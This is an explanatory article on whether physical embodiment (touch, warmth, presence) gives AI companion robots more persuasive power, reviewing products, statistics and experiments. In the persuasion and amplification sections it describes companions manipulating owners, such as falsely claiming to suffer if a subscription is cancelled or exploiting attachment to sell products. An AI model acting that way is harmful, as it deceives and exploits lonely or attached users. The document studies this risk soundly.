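# Physical embodiment and the persuasive power of AI companions

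## What touchable AI companions are and how their influence is measured

An AI companion is a conversational AI system meant for an ongoing personal relationship with its user. Many exist only as an app. A touchable companion has a physical body that the user can hold, stroke or hug, such as a robot pet, a talking toy or a humanlike doll. Companies in Japan, the United States and China sell such products or have announced them. It is hard to study whether the body gives the AI more influence over its owner, partly because the products differ widely in what their bodies do, and partly because "influence" covers several outcomes that do not always change together.

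### What the bodies do

Casio's Moflin is a furry robot pet that weighs about 260 grams and is 18 centimetres long. Kotas (2026), in *KI-Kuscheltier Moflin soll gegen Einsamkeit helfen*, put its price at around 400 Swiss francs. It has a microphone, a speaker, and sensors for touch, light and motion. It can turn and tilt its head, but no other part moves. It makes small animal sounds and does not talk. It learns to recognise the voices it hears most, but it does not understand words. Its software tracks an "emotional" state, which patting, hugging and speaking make more positive and neglect makes more negative. This state determines Moflin's sounds and movements. Casio states that AI simulates these emotions. The company's advertising mentions "warm cuddles", but the specifications list no heater, so the warmth owners feel is mostly their own body heat, held in by the fur.

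Colin Angle, the former head of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, unveiled a prototype called the Familiar in May 2026. *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots with Familiar Machines & Magic* (Crowe, 2026) describes a bear-like, four-legged robot the size of a small dog, with a fuzzy coat that senses touch and 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). A compact on-board AI model interprets facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice. A second program, trained on thousands of very short stories, then picks a suitable behaviour. The Familiar has no screen and does not speak, but it can follow its owner from room to room and start physical contact. Angle spoke of a nudge to go outside, and *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* (Banino, 2026) mentions a nuzzle for an owner under stress. Angle told Crowe that a knitted cover helps the electronics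 stay cool, but did not describe a heater. The company expects to start selling the Familiar in 2027, for roughly what it costs to keep a dog.

RealDoll, an American maker of silicone sex dolls, began by adding conversation to its dolls. In an interview for SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026), the company's president, Sue Ennis, described a robotic head that talks, blinks and pivots on a non-robotic doll body. The doll and a phone app will share one AI memory, so the owner can talk to the head at home and to an avatar of the same character elsewhere. Owners will also be able to load a chatbot personality they already have a relationship with. Twelve owners were testing the first units in October 2026, and Ennis expected a price of $21,000 to $24,000. The robots had not gone on general sale by early December. The male dolls that RealDoll launched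 on 16 November contain no AI and do not connect to an app, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's Logan* (2026).

A doll of this kind cannot reach for anyone because its owner has to pose its limbs by hand. Its motors sit mainly in the head, according to Mchunu (2026), whose blog post *RealDoll Harmony Review (2026)* restates the manufacturer's data for the current model, including the hand-posed limbs. That model responds to touch through an electronic insert that detects movement and triggers vocal feedback. RealDoll X's *How can we help you?*, an undated help page for an earlier product line, promised warmth and touch sensors "soon".

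| Body | Talks | Gives off heat | Initiates touch | Responds to touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moflin | No, makes sounds | No heater listed | No | Yes |
| Familiar (prototype) | No | None described | Yes, nudges and nuzzles | Yes, through its coat |
| RealDoll's planned robots | Yes | Promised for an earlier line | No, the head alone moves | Current model does, in one part |

Of the three, only the RealDoll robots strictly meet the definition of a touchable companion, because Moflin and the Familiar do not converse. Those two are still useful cases because they show what a body does with almost no language. Sharp's Poketomo, a palm-sized robot meerkat, can talk, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026). Real heat is rarer, but the Chinese firm DroidUp says its humanoid Moya has a skin temperature of 32 to 36 °C, according to TechRadar's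 *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in from the uncanny*. DroidUp presents Moya as a "social companion robot" for reducing loneliness, according to eWeek's *China's $170K 'Social Companion' Robot Draws Awe, Unease Worldwide*.

### Six cues that a body can supply

A person who hugs a heated, talking robot receives several physical cues at once. To learn which cue matters, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others constant.

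- Physical presence means that the robot is in the same room as the person. The usual comparison is the same robot with the same script on a screen or in virtual reality.
- Softness is a property of the surface. A fur cover and a hard plastic shell on the same machine would isolate it.
- Physical warmth is the temperature of a surface felt on the skin. It is easy to confuse with interpersonal warmth, the judgement that someone is friendly, kind and well-meaning.
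- Touch by the user covers stroking, holding and hugging, whatever the object does in return. A cushion allows all of it.
- Robot-initiated touch is the reverse: the machine reaches out to the person. Of the three main products above, only the Familiar does this.
- Response to touch means that the robot's behaviour depends on how the person handles it. To test it, an experimenter could compare a robot that chirps when stroked with one that chirps at random.

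DroidUp's founder, Li Qingdu, conflated physical and emotional warmth when he told an interviewer, in remarks quoted by TechRadar, that "a robot that truly serves human life should be warm". Heating a robot's skin to 34 °C is an engineering task, but whether the heat makes the robot seem kind is a hypothesis about people that researchers can test separately. A group at the University of Milan, working with engineers in Chieti-Pescara, proposes to do so in PIS's *Warming Technotouch up*. They have no results yet, but they predict that a robot's touch will reduce stress and strengthen social bonding when the contact surface is warm, and that a cooler surface may undermine both.

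Experiments that test one physical cue at a time can miss effects that depend on several cues together. Heat might do nothing in a cup or a cushion but have a considerable effect in a body that also talks and remembers. Comparing a complete heated, hugging robot with a tablet could capture that combined effect. But if people yielded more to the robot, the comparison wouldn't show which feature was responsible, so a designer or regulator wouldn't know which one to worry about.

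### Five outcomes

Liking is the simplest outcome, and experimenters usually measure it with a rating scale just after the encounter. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone who could let you down. Researchers can measure it with questionnaires or through behaviour, such as how much money a person hands to a partner who is free to keep it. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which the person seeks closeness and is distressed by loss, so a twenty-minute laboratory session cannot really measure it. (Casio's timetable, in which "attachment begins" around day 25, describes the robot's programmed behaviour towards its owner, not the owner's attachment.) Compliance means doing what was asked, whether or not one's opinion has changed. Attitude change is a change of opinion, which researchers measure by asking the same question before and after the message, or by comparing people who heard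 the message with people who did not.

A Familiar might nudge its owner every evening when they have been on the phone too long. If the owner put the phone down early on 5 nights in 30 before the robot arrived and now does so on 25, compliance has risen fivefold. This may be because the nudging is annoying and getting up makes it stop, much as drivers fasten their seat belts to silence the chime. In that case, liking has probably fallen. The owner's attitude to phones may not have changed, and they may not trust the robot's judgement at all. The robot would therefore seem strongly influential in a study that measured only compliance, and a failure in one that measured only liking.

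People can adore a robot pet and find it as comforting as its maker hopes even if it has no way to recommend a product or a political candidate, so their affection and comfort don't show that it can persuade them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and a case in between

Persuasion is a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices caused by communication. It overlaps with compliance, since a person who agrees to a request has changed a choice, but it also includes changes of mind that lead to no action. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses. A companion is persuading its owner when it says a walk would help them sleep and gives a reason they can check. If it falsely claims that it will suffer when the owner cancels the subscription, it is manipulating them by exploiting their sympathy.

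The Familiar's nudge is harder to classify. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company, told Banino in an interview that the robot notices when someone has been "settled and disengaged for a long time", comes over and invites them to move. It offers no reason, because it cannot speak. If the nudge works, it is because people find it hard to ignore a small creature that seems to want something, even though the robot has no wants. That counts towards manipulation. However, the robot acts openly, and the owner bought it partly for this purpose and can ignore the invitation. Renfrew adds that the company has no business model that profits from the owner's time with the robot.

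The definition concerns how the influence works, not whom it serves, so a well-intended nudge can still meet it. Consent probably matters more than intentions. An owner who knows what the nudge is for and wants it is using it much like an alarm clock. The same nudge would look very different if it steered a lonely person towards a purchase, or if the owner did not know what triggered it.

### The statistics

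The experiments on presence, warmth and touch report their results in a few standard measures. In an invented example, 100 people each meet a talking robot that asks them to stay and fill in a long questionnaire. Half of them hug the robot first. Thirty of the 50 who hug it stay, compared with 20 of the 50 who don't.

An effect size is a standard measure of how large a difference or association is. When both variables are of the yes-or-no kind, as here, researchers often use φ (phi), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. Multiply the huggers who stayed by the non-huggers who left, subtract the product of the other two counts, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

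$$\varphi = \frac{30 \times 30 - 20 \times 20}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = \frac{500}{2500} = 0.20$$

So a φ of 0.20 can mean 60 per cent against 40 per cent, which a charity or a salesperson would care about.

The correlation coefficient r serves the same purpose for quantities that vary by degrees. Suppose five owners hold their robots for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours a week and score 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 respectively on an attachment scale. The two rise together, though not perfectly, so r is 0.80. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, here 64 per cent. In psychology an r of 0.20 is much more typical, which gives a share of only 4 per cent.

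The usual measure of a difference between two averages is d, the difference divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). If huggers rate their trust in the robot at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, non-huggers rate it at 4.6, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the scores are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen hugger would out-score a randomly chosen non-hugger about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate it. With ten people in each group, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.48, but with a hundred in each, the two are practically the same.

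Any such figure is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives its margin of error. In the questionnaire experiment, the difference was 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 39. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true difference. With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 14 and 26.

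Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance when an effect of a given size exists. A study needs about 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5), and nearly 400 per group for d = 0.2. With 20 per group, the chance of detecting a medium effect is only about one in three, so a null result is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

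A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, so it can help interpret null results by providing evidence for "no effect". Suppose that half of all people agree to a request without a hug, and the rival hypothesis is that a hug raises the share to 70 per cent. If 14 of 20 people agree after a hug, the data are about 5 times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under no effect. If only 10 agree, the data are nearly 6 times as probable under no effect, which is positive evidence that the hug did not have the proposed effect. The result depends on the rival hypothesis. With 20 people, an increase from 50 to 52 per cent would be almost impossible to tell from no effect.

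Preregistration means publishing a dated plan, with the hypothesis, sample size and main outcome, before collecting data. If a team measures all five outcomes above for a robot that affects none of them, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A team with no fixed plan can then present that outcome as the one it set out to test.

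Publication bias similarly distorts the findings of a whole field when journals and authors favour positive results. If 20 studies each test a touch effect whose true size is a d of 0.2, with 20 people per group, about two will reach significance. With samples that small, the observed d must be at least 0.64 to be significant. If only those two studies are published, readers will see an effect that is more than three times its true size and appears to have been replicated.

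## Three views of what a body adds to an AI's influence

People who build and study social robots disagree about how a robot's soft, warm body affects its owner's judgement. On the amplification view, the body adds substantially to the AI's influence. On the sceptical view, it adds little reliable influence, and most of the influence comes from the conversation. On the benefit view, the body's main effect is comfort and support, which is worth having. These labels are not the researchers' own, and several accept parts of more than one view.

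### The amplification view

The case for amplification has four premises:

1. People respond socially to machines that give social cues. They do so without reflection, even when they know that they are dealing with a machine.
2. A body can give more of these cues than a screen, including touch and warmth, which are among the first signals of care an infant receives.
3. A body therefore leads people to trust and cherish a machine more than its conduct has earned.
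4. People yield more readily to someone they trust and cherish, and a machine has no conscience to stop it from exploiting this.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, called the first premise the media equation, short for "media equal real life". *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* summarises the theory as saying that a few cues, namely interactivity, language and a role that people traditionally fill, are enough to prompt a social response. For thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the human brain learned to treat whatever shows it as human. Reeves and Nass thought that age and knowledge made no difference, writing that "*all* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media".

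*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the founding experiment of CASA ("computers are social actors"), which Nass's group published in 1994. A computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks than when someone else does, and the students treated the computer the same way. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each group.

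The computer in that experiment had no face, voice or body, and its text never used the word "I". This makes the politeness more surprising, but it also casts doubt on the second premise, because if plain text on a monitor can trigger a social response, fur and heat may add little.

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz and the psychologist Charles Crowell think a body does matter. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* they argue that because people have bodies themselves, they more readily project human qualities onto things that also have bodies. People also read intentions from posture, gesture and expression quickly and automatically, and a robot that moves and decides for itself gives them many such cues.

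Scheutz and Crowell's own evidence is thin. In one set of experiments, with 35 people across several conditions, a robot warned its human teammate that its battery was running low. For some participants its voice also sounded increasingly stressed, and those participants came to agree more that robots should have goals of their own. But everyone worked with a robot, so the experiments tested the effect of its tone of voice, not its body. Scheutz and Crowell call the support indirect. They also mention unpublished data in which people found some factual presentations more credible from a computer than from a human. If that holds, a body that makes an AI seem more human could make it less believable on matters of fact.

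Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, describes in *Diary* (2006) a nursing-home resident whose son had broken off contact with her. The woman stroked Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch, and told it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you." Turkle comments that Paro "understood nothing". In her account, such machines press people's "Darwinian" buttons, by making eye contact, for example, and people respond as though they were in a relationship. ASME, the American engineering society, reports that she thinks this happens even when people know they are interacting with a machine.

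Turkle attributes people's attachment to machines mainly to nurturing, which she calls a "killer app". People bond with a machine that prompts them to look after it. Her first example is the Tamagotchi, a virtual creature on a tiny screen in a plastic egg. Nobody could stroke or hug it, so nurturing can create a bond without a touchable body. But a six-year-old told her that his Furby, a furry robot toy, was "more alive than a Tamagotchi because it likes to sleep with me". The amplification view needs this comparison, though a child's remark is not a measurement.

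Scheutz argues for the fourth premise in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. Human emotional bonds evolved between partners who both had them, and a friend tempted to cheat you may be held back by empathy and guilt. A robot has neither, so the bond runs in one direction. Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes control of a household robot and uses its relationship with the owner to sell products. He warns that social robots could "possibly completely destroy human societies" in this way, and proposes building robots that can have feelings about themselves and others.

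A company could do what the hacker does without breaking in. The argument explains why influence over an attached owner would be dangerous, but not how much of that influence comes from the body, since an app has no conscience either. Scheutz's group later took a milder position in *Examining attachment to robots*. Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022) still list deception and subconscious influence among the risks, but they want to rethink relationships with robots to keep the benefits of attachment.

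### How touch and warmth might produce trust

Researchers have proposed three routes by which contact could lead to trust. One begins with a particular type of nerve. When a hand strokes someone's forearm, thick, fast fibres report where the contact is and what it feels like. Thin fibres called C-tactile fibres respond as well, but they conduct about fifty times more slowly and produce no distinct sensation of their own. Birznieks (2025), in *C-tactile afferents*, describes them as a "stealth emotional processing system". The route from these fibres to trust would have four steps:

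1. A surface at skin temperature moves across hairy skin at about 3 centimetres per second, and the fibres fire. They respond less to fast strokes.
2. Their signals travel mainly to the posterior insula, a part of the brain that has a role in emotion.
3. The body releases oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and stress falls.
4. The person comes to trust whoever, or whatever, is doing the stroking.

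Physiologists have observed the first step directly, by inserting a fine electrode into a nerve of an awake volunteer. As evidence for the second, McGlone (2026) cites brain imaging of patients who had lost their fast touch fibres, in *C-low threshold mechanoreceptors*. An experiment on stressed rats supports the third, at least for stress. Rats stroked for ten minutes a day at 5 centimetres per second behaved less anxiously than rats stroked at 30, so the speed of the stroke mattered, not just the handling. The fourth step, the one that would give a robot influence, is an extrapolation. Birznieks adds that even linking these fibres to pleasure may be too simple, because they also seem to play a part in pain.

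The location of C-tactile fibres matters for robot pets, and the sources disagree about whether the palm has any. According to *A topographical and physiological exploration of C-tactile afferents*, researchers first found them in the face, then in large numbers in the arm, and later in the leg. In some nerve branches of the forearm, they make up as many as 40 per cent of the fibres an electrode encounters. McGlone writes that the palm has no proven functional ones, and *Is cultural context the crucial touch?* uses the palm as a comparison site on the assumption that it has none. Birznieks, however, notes that researchers have occasionally found them in hairless skin. Recordings from the hand suggest that they are about seven times sparser there than in hairy skin. Most likely, the palm has a few whose function nobody has yet shown.

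Owners stroke a Moflin with the palm and fingers, which are mostly the wrong skin for this route. The route would work better with a robot that strokes its owner's forearm, or a furry one that rubs against an arm or cheek. A motionless hug suits it poorly because it involves hardly any stroking. Designers also have a reason to heat the robot's surface, since the fibres respond best to touch at skin temperature.

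A second route concerns heat itself. IJzerman, Coan and colleagues (2015), in *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates*, start from the fact that keeping a stable body temperature is among an animal's most pressing tasks. Company reduces the energy this takes. *Modernizing Relationship Therapy through Social Thermoregulation Theory* cites the degu, a Chilean rodent, which used 40 per cent less energy when it lived with three or five others than when it lived alone. For a human infant, warmth on the skin also means that a caregiver is near. *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth* explains the hypothesis that warmth and closeness may become linked, so that in later life physical warmth can evoke a feeling of connection, and connection can evoke a feeling of physical warmth. If so, a heated robot would feel trustworthy because people learned in infancy to associate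 warmth with being cared for.

Degus save energy by huddling, but this does not show that a warm object makes a person trusting. Studies of people offer closer evidence. *Physical and social warmth* describes a week-long study in which body temperature and feelings of social connection varied together, and a diary study of 235 people with a similar result. But feeling connected may warm people, rather than the reverse. Experiments in which people held something warm, including the famous ones with hot coffee, have had mixed results. The theory also leaves open how much a warm robot's effect would depend on room temperature. The robot should do more for someone in a cold room if the link between warmth and connection depends on a person's current need for heat, but room temperature should matter less if the link is left over from infancy.

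In the third view, a body adds to an AI's influence through how people interpret its touch. *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021) describes a model by the psychologists Brett Jakubiak and Brooke Feeney, in which a person reads an affectionate touch as a sign of love and care, feels secure and becomes less stressed. The model also has a biological pathway that needs no interpretation. According to earlier work, a touch must convey concern and be no more intimate than the recipient wants, or it can put people off. In one experiment that Hoffmann and Krämer review, people playing hospital patients enjoyed a robot's touch more when it was supposedly cleaning their skin than when the touch had no clear purpose.

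Owners are better protected from influence by this route than by the other two. If a touch works because the owner takes it as a sign of care, remembering that the machine doesn't care should weaken the effect. Remembering this may not help when a touch works through nerve fibres or skin temperature, and that kind of influence is closer to manipulation.

### The sceptical view

Heyselaar repeated the 1994 politeness experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. Both groups rated the computer 5.7 on average, for an effect size (d) of −0.03. The original difference corresponds to a d of about 1.6, which is very large. With only ten people per group, the original study needed a d above roughly 0.9 to reach significance. The replication's 95 per cent confidence interval, about −0.4 to 0.3, rules out an effect close to the original size but does not rule out a small one.

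Sceptics can build a general case on results of this kind:

1. People's social response to machines is not a fixed reflex, because it fades as a technology becomes familiar.
2. Many experiments with robots record people's first encounter with one, so novelty inflates their results.
3. When researchers test presence, warmth and touch separately, the effects are small, inconsistent or unreplicated.
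4. What a machine says and does changes people's behaviour more than its physical form.

For the first two premises, Heyselaar points to robot tutors, which at first taught children more than ordinary methods did but lost much of that advantage after three weeks. People who talked to a chatbot over three weeks rated it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation, though it was a far poorer conversationalist than today's AI companions, which may hold people's interest for longer. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of small, considerate choices for use with robots, and also found that people were less considerate towards the robots than people are towards humans.

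Findings on touch are also inconsistent. Hoffmann and Krämer cite experiments in which a robot's touch raised people's physiological arousal and another in which it affected neither their arousal nor their opinion of the robot. In another experiment they describe, which bears on the fourth premise, people watched videos of a robot that did or did not exchange touches with a person. They preferred the robot to touch when it offered help without being asked, and not to touch when it helped only on request. Scheutz and Crowell's finding about a stressed voice fits the sceptics' case at least as well as their own, since the voice changed opinions with no change to the body.

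Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, reviewed 39 studies of health robots and sorted the robots' methods into 24 strategies. The robots gave feedback on performance in 59 per cent of the studies, instructions in 49 per cent and suggestions in 38 per cent. A phone app can do all three, but these figures measure how often designers used each strategy, not how well it worked.

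Heyselaar's result also gives sceptics only limited support, because it concerns one kind of politeness towards one kind of desktop computer. Participants may have assumed that the two machines were connected, in which case they could have been polite to both. Heyselaar's explanation is that people still respond socially to new technology. Touchable companions are new to nearly everyone, so they may well evoke that response for some years yet.

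Familiarity doesn't have to make people warier, either. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the theory in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines, replacing the ones they use with other people. Someone whose robot has given good advice for a year might reasonably have learned to follow it.

### The benefit view

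A 74-year-old man named Andy told Turkle about waking up to the face of his robotic baby doll: "it makes me feel so nice, like somebody is watching over me." On the benefit view, this is the main thing a touchable body does, and it is good. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many people get too little affectionate touch, and this harms them.
2. A touchable machine can supply part of what they lack.
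3. When such a machine also influences behaviour, it can steer people towards things they want for themselves, such as exercise or keeping up a treatment.
4. Comfort and welcome influence are worth having, even if the machine feels nothing.

McGlone, a neuroscientist, is the most enthusiastic about the first two premises. He writes of an "increasingly touch-deprived world", blames the lure of social media, and compares gentle touch to a vitamin that works in doses of a few minutes a day. He wants engineers to develop medical devices that stimulate C-tactile fibres. But in the human study he relies on most, people stroked the children by hand. The children, who lived in orphanages and foster homes, had healthier levels of a stress hormone after five or six weeks of daily stroking. The comparison group were children living with their own families, so the study cannot separate the effect of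 the strokes from the effect of the attention that came with them. A machine could deliver the strokes, but it is less certain that it could replace the attention.

For the third premise, the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed give examples of welcome influence. Of the 39 studies, 22 concerned physical activity, nine concerned diet, and a few concerned medication, alcohol or hand hygiene. One robot said it would be a good idea to drink some water now. The most common robot, used in 12 studies, was Nao, a small humanoid with a hard plastic shell, so this research provides little evidence about softness or warmth.

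Xu and colleagues think that a robot's presence can make people take its advice more seriously, which is also part of the amplification view. If a body helps persuade someone to take their tablets, it could also help persuade them to buy a supplement they don't need. The two views therefore agree on much of the psychology and differ over who will control the robot and what they will want. When Banino asked about the Familiar's purpose, Renfrew, a co-founder of the company that makes it, compared it to a smartwatch and said the test was whether owners end up "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". That is a reasonable standard, but someone would have to measure both outcomes to show that the robot meets it.

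Turkle's objection would stand even if the maker had no bad motives. A relationship built on a pretence of care might be good for people in the "feel good" sense but bad for them in a moral sense. She also asks whether robots for lonely people will make everyone else less inclined to look for other solutions. Defenders of the benefit view can reply that comfort doesn't require reciprocity. A hot bath comforts people without caring about them, and nobody calls it deceitful. This reply is more convincing for an owner who sees the robot that way than for the woman with Paro, who came to believe that the robot was sad.

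### Four questions that divide the views

The three views differ on four questions: whether physical presence changes what people do, whether physical warmth does, whether touch does, and whether attachment makes people easier to influence. Few of the sources above answer all four, so some of these predictions are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Amplification view | Sceptical view | Benefit view |
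|---|---|---|---|
| Does physical presence change behaviour? | Yes, substantially, whatever the robot asks for | A little at first, then less as novelty fades | Yes, towards goals people already have |
| Does physical warmth change behaviour? | Yes, by raising trust | No reliable effect | It adds comfort but changes few choices |
| Does touch change behaviour? | Yes, especially when the robot initiates it | Little, if its words and conduct stay the same | It calms people and helps them keep up routines they want |
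| Does attachment make people easier to influence? | Yes, even against their own interests | Perhaps, but conversation creates most of the attachment | Yes, but mainly towards things they welcome |

An experiment in which a robot encourages exercise can't distinguish the amplification view from the benefit view, because both predict that people will exercise more. To distinguish them, researchers would need to have the robot ask for something people have reason to refuse, such as an overpriced purchase or a private detail. To test the sceptical view, they would need to compare the same AI with and without the body for more than about three weeks, because novelty has previously worn off in about that time.

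The fourth question is the hardest to study. "Attachment" can mean anything from mild fondness to a bond whose loss causes grief. *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (Rabb, Law and colleagues, 2021) therefore places human-robot bonds on a spectrum from weak to strong. Cause and effect are also easy to confuse. If attached owners follow more of their robot's suggestions, the attachment may be the cause, or trusting people may be quicker both to bond and to agree. Researchers could address this by randomly assigning volunteers a robot or an app, waiting several months, and comparing how the two groups respond to the same requests. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research centre, has called for large, long-term studies in realistic settings of how relationships with social robots affect people's attachment and their autonomy in making decisions.

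## Whether a robot in the room persuades more than words on a screen

Physical presence is the easiest of a body's cues to test, because an experimenter can show people the same robot on a screen without changing its script. Roboticists at Yale University published the best-known test in 2011. People moved books at the request of a humanoid robot, which was either in the room or on a live video link. They greeted it and cooperated readily in both cases. The robot then asked them to throw a pile of books into a rubbish bin, an odd request that they were more likely to follow when it was in the room. They also kept further away from the robot than from its image, as people do with a stranger.

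The difference remained when the Yale team added three-dimensional information to the video to make the robot's gestures clear. Gestures are harder to read in a flat picture, so the difference might otherwise have come from viewers being unsure what the robot meant.

This is good evidence for the amplification view, because presence made a difference where people had a reason to hesitate and little or none where they didn't. But it is evidence about compliance. The volunteers didn't have to believe that the books were rubbish, and in a university laboratory they could reasonably assume that someone would retrieve them. The result might have been different if the volunteers had stood to lose something by complying.

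### A diet coach and a tutor

The classic evidence from people's homes comes from Autom, a tabletop robot that coached people on weight loss. It had a moving head and eyes, a camera for finding the user's face, and a touch screen. Once or twice a day, it spent about five minutes asking what the user had eaten and how much they had exercised, offering advice and making small talk. Kidd and Breazeal (2008), in *Robots at Home*, compared it with a touch-screen computer running the same software and with a paper log. Forty-five people who wanted to lose weight each used one of the three systems for up to six weeks, with 15 people per system.

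People with the robot kept their records for 50.6 days on average, compared with 36.2 days for the computer and 26.7 for paper. The robot's average exceeds the six-week study period because people carried on after it ended. This is a respectable result, given that the novelty of robot tutors and chatbots had worn off in about three weeks. Judging by the statistics, however, the comparison appears to have included only 33 of the 45 participants. If some of the missing people had given up early, leaving them out would distort the averages.

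A bigger problem with the comparison is that the computer had no eyes and showed its words silently on a screen, while Autom said them aloud. The study shows that a talking robot with a face held people's interest for longer than a silent screen did, and the voice may explain much of the difference. A phone that can hold a conversation would also be a far stronger comparison than a silent touch screen.

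Kidd and Breazeal also measured "working alliance" with a scale from psychotherapy that covers trust and a sense of shared goals. On a range from 0 (strong agreement) to 600 (strong disagreement), robot users averaged 68 and computer users 234. The machines asked these questions themselves, and people may be polite to a machine that asks for their opinion of it. A longer paper version at the end of the study avoided this problem, and the robot scored better on that too.

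All three groups lost about the same share of their body weight: 2.2 per cent with the robot, 2.0 with the computer and 2.4 with paper. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they thought six weeks was too short for better record-keeping to make a measurable difference to weight. The robot helped people stick to something they had already decided to do, which both the benefit view and the amplification view predict.

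*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports an experiment that separated the effect of a robot's presence from that of its voice. In it, 100 people solved puzzles under one of five conditions: no advice, random advice from a robot, or personalised advice from the robot's voice alone, a video of the robot, or the robot in the room. The robot in the room helped people learn more. Since the voice-only group also heard the tutor, speech can't explain the whole advantage. With about 20 people per condition, though, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The experiment also measured learning from good advice, which is very different from giving in to a salesperson's bad advice.

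Two experiments suggest that a robot's physical presence may change what people do without helping them take in more of what it says. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) had people do a health interview with either a robot or a character on a screen. People remembered less of the conversation with the robot, perhaps because its novelty distracted them. But in a later experiment by the same four researchers, people who heard health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than people who got the same information from a screen.

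### What the pooled results show

A single experiment of this size can easily mislead, so reviewers have tried to combine the results of many. Li's survey *The benefit of being physically present* (2015) covered 33 experiments that compared robots with virtual agents. Li looked at the direction of each result and found that robots were more persuasive, made a better impression and led to better performance in the room than on a screen. People responded no differently to a filmed robot than to an animated character. Sharing a room with a robot therefore seems to matter more than knowing it has a body.

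Counting how many studies favour the robot is a crude method because it gives small and large studies equal weight and ignores the size of the differences. If ten 20-person studies slightly favour the robot and one 1,000-person study finds no difference, the count is ten to one for the robot. Publication bias makes the count even less reliable.

*A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022) covers 60 studies from 54 papers. Of those studies, 32 had fewer than 20 participants and only three had more than 100. The reviewers concluded that social robots generally influence people more than pamphlets, phones and non-social robots do. The findings were mixed when robots were compared with virtual agents, which is the comparison that matters for an AI companion on a phone. Nearly all of this evidence is about robots that could not hold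 a conversation on their own. Liu and colleagues searched the literature in 2019, and most of the experiments they found used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person controls the robot.

A meta-analysis improves on counting by averaging effect sizes and giving more weight to larger studies. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, did this using only studies that compared the same type of robot in the room with a version on a screen or in virtual reality. The three outcomes were anthropomorphism (attributing human characteristics to the robot), social presence (the feeling of dealing with a real social actor) and engagement (the user's wish to keep the interaction going, which some studies measured through ratings and others through behaviour). The results below exclude a few outliers.

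| Outcome | Studies | People | Average r | 95% interval for r | Same interval as d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | −0.37 to 0.30 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | −0.90 to 0.32 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.42 to 0.04 | −0.93 to 0.08 |

Esterwood and colleagues never state outright which way the scale runs, but they describe the figures as the effect of using a non-physical robot. A negative value therefore most likely means that the robot on the screen or in virtual reality scored lower. If so, all three averages favour the robot in the room, though none significantly.

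Esterwood and colleagues take the lack of significant differences as a sign that non-physical robots are "viable alternatives" for research. The intervals don't support anything so comfortable. The last column converts each r to a d with the standard formula for two equal groups:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

For social presence, the data are compatible with anything from a large effect in favour of the robot in the room (d = 0.90) to a smaller effect in favour of the screen (d = 0.32). The result therefore doesn't show whether a physical body increases or reduces social presence.

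To show that two things are equivalent, researchers have to choose a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, then show that the true difference lies inside it. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested whether a model's supposed nationality affected how far it changed people's attitudes, using a margin of d = ±0.28, the smallest effect the study had the power to detect. The difference fell inside the margin, so the researchers could call the two versions statistically equivalent. That margin is about ±0.14 on the r scale. The intervals for social presence and engagement extend roughly three times as far on the negative side, and even the interval for anthropomorphism extends slightly beyond the margin.

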